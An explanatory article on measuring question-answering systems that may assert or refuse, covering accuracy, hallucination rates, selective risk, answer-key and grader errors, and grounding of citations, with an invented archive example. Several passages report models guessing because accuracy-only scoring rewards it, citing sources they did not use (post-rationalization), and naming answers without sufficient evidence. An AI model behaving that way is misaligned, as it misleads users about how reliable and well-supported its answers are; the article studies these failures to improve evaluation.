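# Measuring Systems That Assert or Refuse: Correctness, Grounding, Coverage and Calibration Under a Risk Budget

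## What is measured when a system may assert or refuse

Many AI question-answering systems can either assert an answer or refuse to give one when they lack grounds or confidence. Most such systems run on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. People who rely on one, such as a paralegal looking for a precedent or a genealogist working through parish records, need to know how often its answers are right. They also need to know whether those answers rest on evidence or only happen to be right, and whether the system refuses the questions it should. A system can do well on one of these properties and badly on another.

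In retrieval-augmented generation, a common design, a search program finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which answers from them or declines. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests this last step. Its single-document version takes questions that every leading model in the study had answered correctly, then alters the question or the passage so that the answer no longer follows. The damage takes six forms. A word may be ambiguous (a "bat" could be an animal or a piece of sports gear), two figures for the same revenue may contradict each other, or a necessary fact may be missing. The question may presuppose a "Mars division" that the company does not have. It may ask for a city's average income when the passage gives only two people's salaries, or ask which of two paintings is more beautiful when the passage gives only their dimensions. The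 test also includes mild versions of each defect, which should not stop a competent system from answering, so a system that refuses everything scores badly.

A system may have to choose between asserting and refusing even when it is given no documents. SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 short factual questions, can test a model that relies only on what it retains from training. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a model makes one attempt at a problem within a fixed text limit, then submits its answer or withholds it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. The alternative to answering varies, but the possible outcomes are always a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer.

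### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy usually means the share of all questions that a system answers correctly, so a refusal scores zero, just as an error does. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. It had the higher accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini, whose earlier deficit had come from declining to guess, edged ahead, 21.8% to 20.2%.

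If a refusal and a wrong answer both earn zero, models have an incentive to guess, because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. If it guesses 10 September, it has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, and over thousands of questions a model that guesses will outscore one that refuses. The paper reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

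A two-grade scale also gives a lucky guess the same mark as a supported answer. Suppose a reader asks when a mill closed. One assistant finds 1887 in a ledger. Another finds nothing and guesses 1887 because many mills in the district closed around then. Both earn one point. Yang and colleagues faced a similar problem when deciding which questions a model could actually answer. They sampled five answers to each question. For open-ended mathematics, they accepted one correct answer as proof of ability, but for multiple-choice science they required three, because a guess among a few options can easily be right. Repeated sampling filters out some luck, but it doesn't show what an answer is based on, since a model can give the same unsupported answer all five times.

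One fix is to count errors instead of correct answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, so a refusal counts the same as a correct answer. The paper compares two hypothetical models, one that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has a lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%), but the second has higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing what to refuse, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Even refusing questions at random would lower the hallucination rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the share of questions answered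 separately from the error rate among those answers, and plot one against the other as a risk-coverage curve.

Among current models, too, different models lead on accuracy and on hallucination rate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy as of December 2026, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, is close behind Gemini with a hallucination rate of 8%. A low hallucination rate is evidence of restraint, and a model that knows fairly little can achieve it.

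The terms can also mislead because publications define them differently. To calculate a hallucination rate, Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, while Zhang's group divides them by all questions. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), "accuracy" includes correct refusals, and "hallucination" means answering when the system should have refused, even if the answer is true. One part of that study has 100 questions with no evidence attached, where only refusal counts as correct, so a program that refused every question would score 100%.

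Reporting the number of refusals alongside accuracy helps, but it doesn't show whether the system refused the right questions. One of the models that Yang's group trained chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of mathematics questions and could solve 81.8% of the set. Although these totals nearly match, only 79.0% of its decisions to attempt a question or hand it over were right.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) distinguishes wrong answers to answerable questions from any answers to questions that should not get one, and shows that a signal that catches one failure can miss the other. The five models Wagner tested answered questions about things that never happened as fluently as any others. Wagner trained simple detectors on the confidence of the models' outputs and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.84 at telling right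 answers from wrong ones, but only between 0.50 and 0.58 at spotting false premises in real questions from Reddit.

A usable test record therefore has to state, for each question, whether the evidence could settle it and whether the system asserted or refused. For each assertion, it also has to state whether the answer was correct and whether the evidence supported it.

### Refusals that concern harm

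A language model also refuses for reasons unrelated to evidence. For example, it may decline to explain how to build a weapon even though it could answer accurately. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) calls this safety refusal and distinguishes it from epistemic abstention, in which the model declines because its confidence is too low. Safety benchmarks already score how models handle dangerous requests, and Ravikumar argues that including those refusals in a measure of capability would confound safety with capability. A model that became stricter about weapons would appear less knowledgeable. Muhamed and colleagues also set aside such refusals, which they call compliance refusals.

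Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety are not cleanly separated inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used matched sets of prompts to compare a model's internal activity during each. It found that both kinds share a dominant "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that distinguishes refusing from answering, and that the features specific to each kind emerge sharply only in the network's final layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which treats ambiguous questions as a further cause of refusal, also found directions that overlap only in part. Evaluators therefore have reason to sort refusals by the question that prompted them rather than by their wording, since "I can't help with that" may have either cause. The simplest precaution is to keep harmful requests out of the test set. From here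 on, "refusal" means only withholding an answer for lack of grounds or confidence.

### The basic terms

An *assertion* is a response that commits the system to an answer, such as "The charter dates from 1412." A *refusal* is a response that withholds an answer because the system lacks grounds or confidence. "The documents give no date for the charter" is a refusal, even though it conveys some information. An assertion is *correct* if it matches the truth, as established by a reference answer or an expert.

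*Grounds* are the evidence or reasoning available to the system that could support an answer. For a system that solves mathematics problems, they may be a derivation. For an assistant that has to answer from an archive's documents, they are those documents and not anything the model learned in training. An assertion is *grounded* if the available grounds support it and *ungrounded* if they do not, and either kind may be true or false. A refusal is *justified* when the available grounds do not settle the question.

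Other terms describe a system's record over many questions. *Coverage* is the share of all questions on which the system asserts an answer, and *selective risk* is the share of its assertions that are wrong. *Calibration* is how closely the confidence a system states or acts on matches how often it is right.

The tolerable amount of error depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym is less serious than a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. A *risk budget* is the amount of error a user will accept. The user can set it as a points penalty for wrong assertions, with correct ones earning 1 and refusals 0, or as a cap on the error rate. A cap needs a stated denominator. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* divides wrong submissions by all problems, including those on which the model withheld its answer, so this rate is never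 higher than the error rate among submitted answers. Different kinds of failure can also have separate budgets. Wagner allows a rate of 0.15 for answers to unanswerable questions and 0.50 for wrong answers.

### An invented example: 200 questions to an archive

The following example and its numbers are invented. A county archive offers readers an assistant that searches transcripts of the archive's documents and either answers a question or refuses it. The archive tests the assistant with 200 harmless questions. An archivist who can consult the original papers judges whether each assertion is correct and, separately, whether the transcripts support it. She also marks whether the transcripts suffice for each question, meaning that a careful reader would reach a definite answer from them. They suffice for 140 questions but not for the other 60.

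| What the assistant did (invented data) | Documents suffice | Documents do not suffice | All questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asserted: grounded and correct | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| Asserted: grounded and wrong | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Asserted: ungrounded and correct | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Asserted: ungrounded and wrong | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| All assertions | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| Refused | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

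Of the 144 assertions, 118 are correct and 26 wrong. Counted by their support, 106 are grounded and 38 ungrounded.

An assertion can be grounded and still wrong because transcripts contain mistakes. If a clerk copied 1847 as 1841, an assistant that faithfully reports 1841 is supported by its documents but gives the wrong year. Such mistakes also explain the six assertions that are ungrounded but correct even though the documents suffice. In those cases the transcripts support a wrong answer, and the model gives the right one from its training. Where the documents do not suffice, no assertion can be grounded, so all 24 assertions in that column are ungrounded. Ten of them are still correct, through a guess or a recollection, and accuracy would count each of them the same as an answer taken from a correct transcript.

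The assistant also states, with every assertion, how probable it is that the answer is correct. It uses only three values.

| Stated confidence (invented data) | Assertions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.97 | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| 0.85 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Total | 144 | 118 | 26 |

These are the same 144 assertions as in the first table, sorted by confidence instead of by grounds. When the assistant refuses, it states no confidence.

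## When an assertion counts as correct

Evaluators usually compare an answer with an answer key prepared in advance rather than checking it against the truth directly. A program, a language model or an expert may make the comparison. If the key or the grading is wrong, a system can lose marks for a right answer or gain them for a wrong one.

### Comparing an answer with the key

The simplest method is exact match, in which a program checks whether the answer and the key are the same string. This works for multiple-choice letters but is less reliable for dates, since "12 March 1887" and "March 12th, 1887" are different strings, and worse for formulas. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PHYBench, a physics benchmark. The question asks for the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top, where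 each ball has weight P. The key gives √6P/18. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity. PHYBench's grading program compares the form of the two expressions, so it gave the answer a score of zero.

Physicists working with Ansari's group reviewed 308 cases, across six benchmarks, in which a model had apparently failed. The model was wrong in 19 of them. In 194, the question or the answer key was defective, and in the other 95, both were sound but the grader had rejected a correct answer. The group could not count grader errors for two benchmarks because it had no record of individual verdicts. The results for the other four were as follows.

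| Benchmark | Grader | Apparent failures reviewed | Grader error | Faulty question or key | Model error |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PHYBench | Rules | 56 | 40 | 13 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Rules | 74 | 48 | 26 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Rules and a language model | 22 | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | Language model | 98 | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Errors in rule-based grading accounted for 88 of the 130 apparent failures on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. Where a language model did some or all of the grading, grader error explained only 7 of 120. Such errors can also distort comparisons between models, presumably because models write formulas differently. GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 26.5% on PHYBench, 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. After grading corrections, both scored about 90%.

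One remedy is to ask only for answers that have a single form. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and turned formulas into numbers to avoid using a language model as judge, which they considered an extra source of error. One problem originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, convert to photons inside a solid. The researchers added specific values for the material and asked for the rate at two axion masses. After the final runs, they found that two problems still did not fully specify their conventions, and they widened the answer key to accept the conventions that the tested systems had chosen.

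A model grader reads the question, the answer and the key, and decides whether the answer matches the key. It handles unusual wording better, but it can accept answers it should reject. *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, cites a 2024 finding by Stephan and colleagues that model graders tend to accept answers from stronger models even when those answers are wrong. The grader in *Physics* does not solve the problem itself, so it will repeat any mistake in the key. Evaluators can test a grader against people before relying on it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tried several models and chose the one that agreed best with manual grading.

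Experts can recognize valid answers that are missing from the answer key and notice when a question has no single answer. But experts are scarce, and Ansari's group could review only 56 of the 70 challenges in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, because it lacked specialists in the remaining subfields.

### Vague, hedged and mixed answers

Some answers are hard to grade even with a perfect key. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their grading classes with a question that asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. They grade "28.0" as incorrect. They grade "25" as partially correct because it is accurate but lacks the level of detail the question asks for. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value without checking a source, they grade the question as not attempted.

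A grader with only two classes would have to mark "25" as either correct or wrong. If vague answers count as correct, a system can earn marks with statements that are almost certain to be true, such as "the mill closed in the nineteenth century". That reply is penalized as heavily as a false year if vague answers count as wrong. A third class for partial answers avoids this choice, but the evaluator must still decide how much they count towards the final score. The archive example assumes that every assertion is as precise as its question requires, so it has no partial answers to score.

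A hedged reply may still contain an answer. "Probably 24.8, though I'm not certain" commits the system to a figure, so it is an assertion, and a correct one. Jackson and colleagues reserve "not attempted" for replies that give no answer, which leads to the same verdict. How much doubt the system expressed is a matter for calibration. "Either 24.8 or 28.0" commits to neither figure, yet a program that only searches the reply for "24.8" would mark it correct. Evaluators need to decide how to treat such cases before they grade, or different graders may mark the same reply differently.

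Longer answers can be partly true. Suppose an assistant writes a short biography with ten claims, nine true and one false. A grader can split the text into single claims and check each one, which gives a score of 90%. This method locates the error, but it gives a wrong middle name and a wrong cause of death the same weight, and the assistant could raise its score by adding obvious truths. Alternatively, the grader can count the whole answer as wrong if any claim is false.

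Whether an answer is scored by the share of criteria it meets or by whether it meets all of them makes a large difference. In its version of GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis grades 100 tasks against 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task. It reports both the average share of criteria met and the share of answers that meet them all. If a system met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about a quarter of its answers would meet all 13. In practice, failures tend to cluster in the harder tasks, so the gap between the two scores would probably be smaller.

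A list of required points can also miss false statements that nobody anticipated. For a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis therefore has one model list apparently false statements in the finished document and a second re-examine each one. If the second model confirms even one serious false statement, the whole task scores zero. The check compares statements with the case documents, so it is closer to a test of grounding than of correctness, and it does not cover mistakes about the law itself.

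### When the key is wrong

The problems in *TheoPhysEval* came from specialists who had worked out the solutions themselves. Chandra and colleagues at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems besides the one it eventually failed. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The paper does not report how many verdicts changed, but each one moves the score by two percentage points. The agreement is convincing because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess.

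Ordinary tests also have errors in their answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked the keys of several statistics exams and found two errors in the key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. According to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centered model, Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten standard test sets. The report also notes that wrong keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, an Arabic knowledge test, to about 96%. Errors also spread because new benchmarks reuse old questions and their keys.

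Checking every key by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors look for suspicious patterns first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together from the pattern of answers. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of those it did not flag. The method also identified a model that agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Such agreement may mean that the key was in the model's training data.

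*From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the answer keys of 612 medical questions without showing it other models' answers. It flagged 125 questions. Some of their keys were wrong or outdated, but others were merely ambiguous or had an equally defensible alternative. Removing all 125 questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and left their ranking almost unchanged. The researchers had mostly chosen questions that divided the leading models or that all twelve got wrong, so the one-in-five flag rate overstates the error rate of the whole test. The auditor may also share mistakes with the models it is checking, and the researchers have released its verdicts for clinicians to review.

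Most of these audits start from answers that the grader marked wrong. *Jais 3* acknowledges that such an audit cannot detect a defect in a question that every model answers "correctly". The archive example shows how this can bias a score. Suppose the archivist had taken her key from the transcripts instead of the original papers. On the 140 questions that the transcripts can settle, she would have marked 106 of the assistant's 120 assertions as correct, when the true number is 108. She would have passed four wrong answers that repeat a copying mistake and failed six right ones that contradict a faulty transcript. If she then rechecked only the 14 apparent failures against the original papers, she would restore the six but leave the four, and her new total of 112 would be further from the true number than 106 was.

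Corrected benchmark scores need similar care. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues dropped 86 of 202 questions as defective, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. That is roughly 95 right answers out of 202 before the correction and 91 out of 116 after it, so the score rose because there were fewer questions. The model had failed all 86 dropped questions on every attempt in a separate set of runs, so dropping them was very likely to raise its score. The result on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed-matter physics, is stronger evidence that the original score was too low. The experts repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one, and accuracy still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

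### AA-Omniscience and the choice of denominator

The same set of verdicts can produce very different error rates, even when every verdict is right. AA-Omniscience illustrates this because it reports several measures. Models get no documents or web search and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and then revised them for clarity. For instance, it narrowed a question about an unnamed contract-law case to a 2020 Privy Council case.

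Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. To produce it, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones. A grading model, GPT-5.6 Luna, classifies each response as correct, partial, incorrect or not attempted, the same four classes as in the coal-coke example.

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct answers, partial answers, incorrect answers and refusals. The net score is 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), so a wrong answer cancels a correct one and a refusal counts as zero. The hallucination rate is i / (p + i + a). Partial answers count only in the denominator, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by being vague where it would otherwise have been wrong.

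Claude Fable 5.2, whose accuracy is 79%, also has the highest net score on the current board, 67, according to Artificial Analysis. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, and the remaining 9% were refusals or partial answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, but wrong answers make up only 12/91, or about 13%, of the answers that were either correct or wrong. Because the inputs are rounded, the hallucination rate could be between 51% and 63%, and the share of wrong answers between 12% and 14%. The board is consistent with a high rate, since Fable 5.2 is not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

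More precise figures for two earlier models confirm the method. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the original questions, against 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.1 was therefore wrong on 23.8% of all questions and Fable 5 on 22.0%. Subtracting these from the accuracies gives each a net score of 43.4, which matches Artificial Analysis's report that the two were level. The nine-point gap in hallucination rate amounted to fewer than two extra wrong answers per hundred questions.

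Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 4%, well below Fable 5.2's 12%, means that it answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. But an answer from a model with a low rate is not necessarily more likely to be right. Take a hypothetical model with a hallucination rate of 8%, the same as LFM3-1.7B's. If it answered half the questions correctly, about 7% of its answers would be wrong. If it answered only 5% of the questions correctly, about 60% of its answers would be wrong, because it would give so few correct ones.

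A similar case occurred in 2025, when Jackson and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5. Haiku's accuracy was 16% and GPT-5's was 39%. Haiku refused far more often, but its answers were no more reliable. Leaving partial answers aside, about 58% of them were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's.

The archive assistant gave 118 correct answers and 26 wrong ones, for a net score of 46 on the same scale. The table compares its error rates with those of Fable 5.2. The two systems were asked different questions, so the comparison shows only how the arithmetic works.

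| Wrong answers as a share of | Archive assistant (invented data) | Claude Fable 5.2 (derived from rounded figures) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All questions | 26/200 = 13% | about 12% |
| Responses that were not correct (AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate) | 26/82 = 32% | about 57% |
| Assertions (selective risk) | 26/144 = 18% | about 13% |

The assistant has the lower hallucination rate and the higher selective risk. The two measures can also move in opposite directions when a system improves. Suppose the archive transcribes more documents, and the assistant now correctly answers 20 of the questions it used to refuse, without making any new mistakes. Its selective risk falls from 18% to 16%, but its hallucination rate rises from 32% to 42%, because the same 26 errors are now a larger share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

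An archive manager who wants to know how many inquiries will end in false information should use wrong answers as a share of all questions. A reader who already has an answer and wonders whether to trust it needs the selective risk. The hallucination rate describes what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer. It can help in choosing a model that should pass unfamiliar questions to a search tool, and Jackson and colleagues thought models like Haiku might be suitable for this. Even then, the rate is measured on different questions for each model. For Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the board, it covers only the 21% of questions that the model failed to answer correctly, while for a weaker model it also covers many easier ones.

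## When an assertion counts as grounded

An assertion is grounded if the available evidence entails it, meaning that anyone who accepts the evidence as accurate must also accept the assertion. For example, anyone who trusts a ledger entry that the mill closed in 1887 must accept the assertion that it closed that year. An evaluator judges grounding by comparing the assertion with this evidence rather than with an answer key.

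Publications also use "grounded", "faithful" or "attributed" for three other properties: the passage the system cites entails the assertion, the system actually used the evidence to produce its answer, and every step of the reasoning follows from the evidence or from earlier steps. The table gives invented cases in which an assertion has one of the four properties but lacks another. In each case, a reader asks when the mill closed, and the ledger gives 1887.

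| Property | A case that lacks it | What the same case does have |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence entails the assertion | The assistant consults the ledger, misreads the year and answers 1881 | It used the evidence |
| The cited passage entails the assertion | The assistant answers 1887 but cites a letter that mentions the mill and gives no date | The evidence as a whole entails the answer |
| The system used the evidence | The assistant answers 1887 from memory, then cites the ledger | The cited passage entails the answer |
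| Every reasoning step follows | The assistant learns that the owner died in 1887 and assumes that the mill closed the same year | The evidence as a whole entails the answer |

In the 200-question example, the archivist tests only for the first property, and 106 of the assistant's 144 assertions (74%) have it. If she also required the assistant to cite the right transcript, that percentage could fall but not rise.

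### Attribution to identified sources

Much current work on grounding builds on a standard that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) named Attributable to Identified Sources in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Under this standard, a system has to supply a source passage P with its statement s. The statement is attributable if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

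Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". An evaluator can't check that sentence alone, because it doesn't say who "he" is. The evaluator first expands it into a complete statement, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source passage gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date, November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a listener can work it out from those dates, so the statement is attributable.

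People may disagree about how much inference to allow. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the listener also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions. Listeners also draw conclusions that don't follow logically. In an example from *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), a model inferred that some of six sensors had passed a test from the fact that not all of them had. Many people would make the same inference, but all six could have failed.

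Rashkin's group had five annotators judge each output. Before seeing the source, the annotators decided whether they understood the output, because a source can make a vague sentence seem clearer than it is. They then read the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the output. An output failed if it contained even one unsupported detail or a misleading omission.

The standard deliberately does not require a statement to be true. A statement that faithfully repeats a mistaken source passes, and Rashkin's group left the quality of sources to separate measures. This is why four of the archive assistant's wrong answers count as grounded.

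A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't address. Jenkins and Cardei (2026) separate them in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, calling a claim supported if the retrieved passages entail it and refuted if the passages contradict it. A claim that the passages do not support is ungrounded, though it may be true. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes AttrScore, an earlier scheme that similarly distinguishes claims that contradict their citations from claims that go beyond them.

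The same body of evidence can both support and refute a claim. Jenkins and Cardei give the example of a claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. A checker that looked only for support would find the lower figure and miss the higher one. Their method therefore returns supporting and refuting passages as separate sets. It can guarantee how often each set will contain at least one valid passage, provided that the search found one and that new claims resemble those used to set up the method. The guarantee does not cover the final verdict or the truth of the claim.

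In the archive example, "ungrounded" covers both refuted and unaddressed claims. The three-way split would give 106 supported assertions, 14 refuted and 24 ungrounded in Jenkins and Cardei's narrower sense. This count assumes that when the transcripts cannot settle a question, none of them rules out the answer given. A refuted assertion can still be true, since the 14 include the six correct answers that contradict faulty transcripts.

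### Wrong citations and unused evidence

People often reach a valid conclusion but cite the wrong support for it. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) checked 386 logical derivations written by people, whose steps each list the premises they rely on. A language model translated the steps into formal logic, and a solver checked them. The listed premises failed to entail 230 of the steps. For 191 of those, the problem's full set of premises did entail the step, so the conclusion was sound but the list was incomplete or mistaken. Of the remaining 39, 21 were human reasoning errors, and the others came from the translation or the dataset. An evaluator who checked only the cited premises would have counted all 230 steps as unsupported.

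A correct citation does not show that the system used the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that gives Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that supports this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then looked for a matching document, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The answer and the citation are identical in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and has a causal effect on it. An evaluator can test for this effect only by changing the documents or by examining the model's internal activity.

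Wallat and colleagues copied short phrases from a model's answer into other documents that did not support it, then ran the model again. In up to 57% of cases, the model cited the altered document for the same statement. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article on Ledger was still available. Citations moved to the altered passage for between 9% and 15% of the cited sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

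Khan and Bhuyan also counted how often the model cited the same passage with nothing planted in it, a control that the earlier study lacked. The control mattered most in a version of the test that planted words in passages the model had already cited for other sentences. The model cited those passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, because the experimenters had selected passages that it already cited. The high rate with planted words is therefore not strong evidence of post-rationalization.

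Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of their main result. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it may simply be following an instruction to answer from the passages. The experiment shows that matching words can draw a citation away from a better source, but it is weaker evidence about where the model got the answer.

A more direct test is to remove the evidence. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of information at a time, samples four new answers and checks how often the original answer returns. If it keeps returning, the information did not influence the answer. By this definition, a document that only confirms what the model would have said anyway has no influence, so the citation for Berlin could be accurate and still fail this test. In *SELD* (2026), models answered questions correctly from a set of passages and then received a version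 of the passages that no longer supported the answer. The models repeated the correct answer for 18.3% to 22.4% of the questions, and those repeated answers were ungrounded.

Removing a passage also changes the length and format of the input, which might alter the answer, so *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) adds a control that swaps in evidence from an unrelated case. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) uses four edits that call for different responses. If the experimenter rewords the key evidence or adds irrelevant paragraphs, the answer should stay the same. If the experimenter removes the key evidence, the system should report that the document is insufficient, and if the experimenter changes the evidence to support a different answer, the system should give that answer. A system that responds correctly to all four edits is probably using the evidence, but a single changed answer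 shows much less. *Search-G1* (2026) points out that an answer that stays the same after a key fact is replaced is evidence of weak dependence on that fact, while an answer that changes may only reflect confusion or surface copying.

Even when a document supports the answer and the reader can check it, it matters whether the system used the document, because documents can change. If the archivist corrects a faulty transcript, an assistant that reads the transcripts will correct its answer, but one that answers from memory will repeat the old one.

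### Trying every value of a missing fact

Tests of use change the evidence to see whether the system's answer changes. Another counterfactual test changes the unknown facts instead, to see whether the *right* answer changes. If it does, the available evidence cannot settle the question, and any definite answer is ungrounded. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, built an experiment around this test.

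In each of Bronder's tasks, a language model gets a table of five candidates and a rule for choosing one. In one family of tasks, a candidate qualifies only if all its yes-or-no fields are marked YES, and the model may name a candidate only if exactly one qualifies. One field is marked NOT_SUPPLIED. Under the instructions, this means unknown rather than false, and the model may not make assumptions. It may make one query, which would return the missing value. The model must finish by either naming a candidate as established or replying that none is.

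In a simplified case, Ada meets every condition, Ben meets every condition with a known value but has one value missing, and the other three candidates fail. If the missing value is NO, only Ada qualifies and "Ada" is the right answer. If it is YES, both qualify and the right answer is "not established". A model that answers "Ada" without querying the missing value has therefore made an ungrounded assertion, and the evaluator can determine this without knowing the value. An answer can still be grounded when some evidence is missing. If Ben had failed another condition, "Ada" would be right whether the missing value was YES or NO, so that answer would be grounded.

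To separate support from luck, Bronder built two hidden worlds for each prompt that differ in the missing value. The named candidate is right in one world and wrong in the other, but the model gets the same text in both and cannot tell them apart. An ungrounded answer can therefore be right only by luck, and the test classifies it as ungrounded in both worlds.

Bronder ran 256 prompts twice each on a fixed setup of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model used its query in 469 of the 512 responses. In 33 (6.4%), it named a candidate without enough evidence. In one of these, the model wrote that the missing field could matter, but then ruled out the rival because the field was not confirmed as YES. The instructions had forbidden treating an unknown as a NO. The 33 failures involved 31 prompts, 29 of which failed in only one of their two runs, so a single run per prompt would have missed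 many of them.

Bronder then returned to the point where each of the 33 answers had occurred and continued the conversation in three ways. The added replies had the same format and length and differed by a single character, which encoded the value of the missing field.

| Reply added after the ungrounded answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the answer | The model withdrew 33 of 33 answers |
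| Evidence for the answer | The model kept 33 of 33 answers |
| No information | The model withdrew 0 of 33 answers |

The empty reply shows that another turn in the conversation did not make the model reconsider unless it supplied the missing evidence. Bronder also changed the meaning of the codes from prompt to prompt, so the model could not have been withdrawing its answer whenever it saw a particular letter.

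In a separate experiment, the model gave 21 ungrounded answers in 64 cases that required the missing evidence. Eleven were right by luck, so an accuracy check would have caught only the ten wrong ones. An automatic rule detected all 21 with the counterfactual test and supplied the evidence. The model then corrected the ten wrong answers and kept the eleven right ones, which now had support. The number of correct answers rose from 54 to 64, while the number of supported answers rose from 43 to 64.

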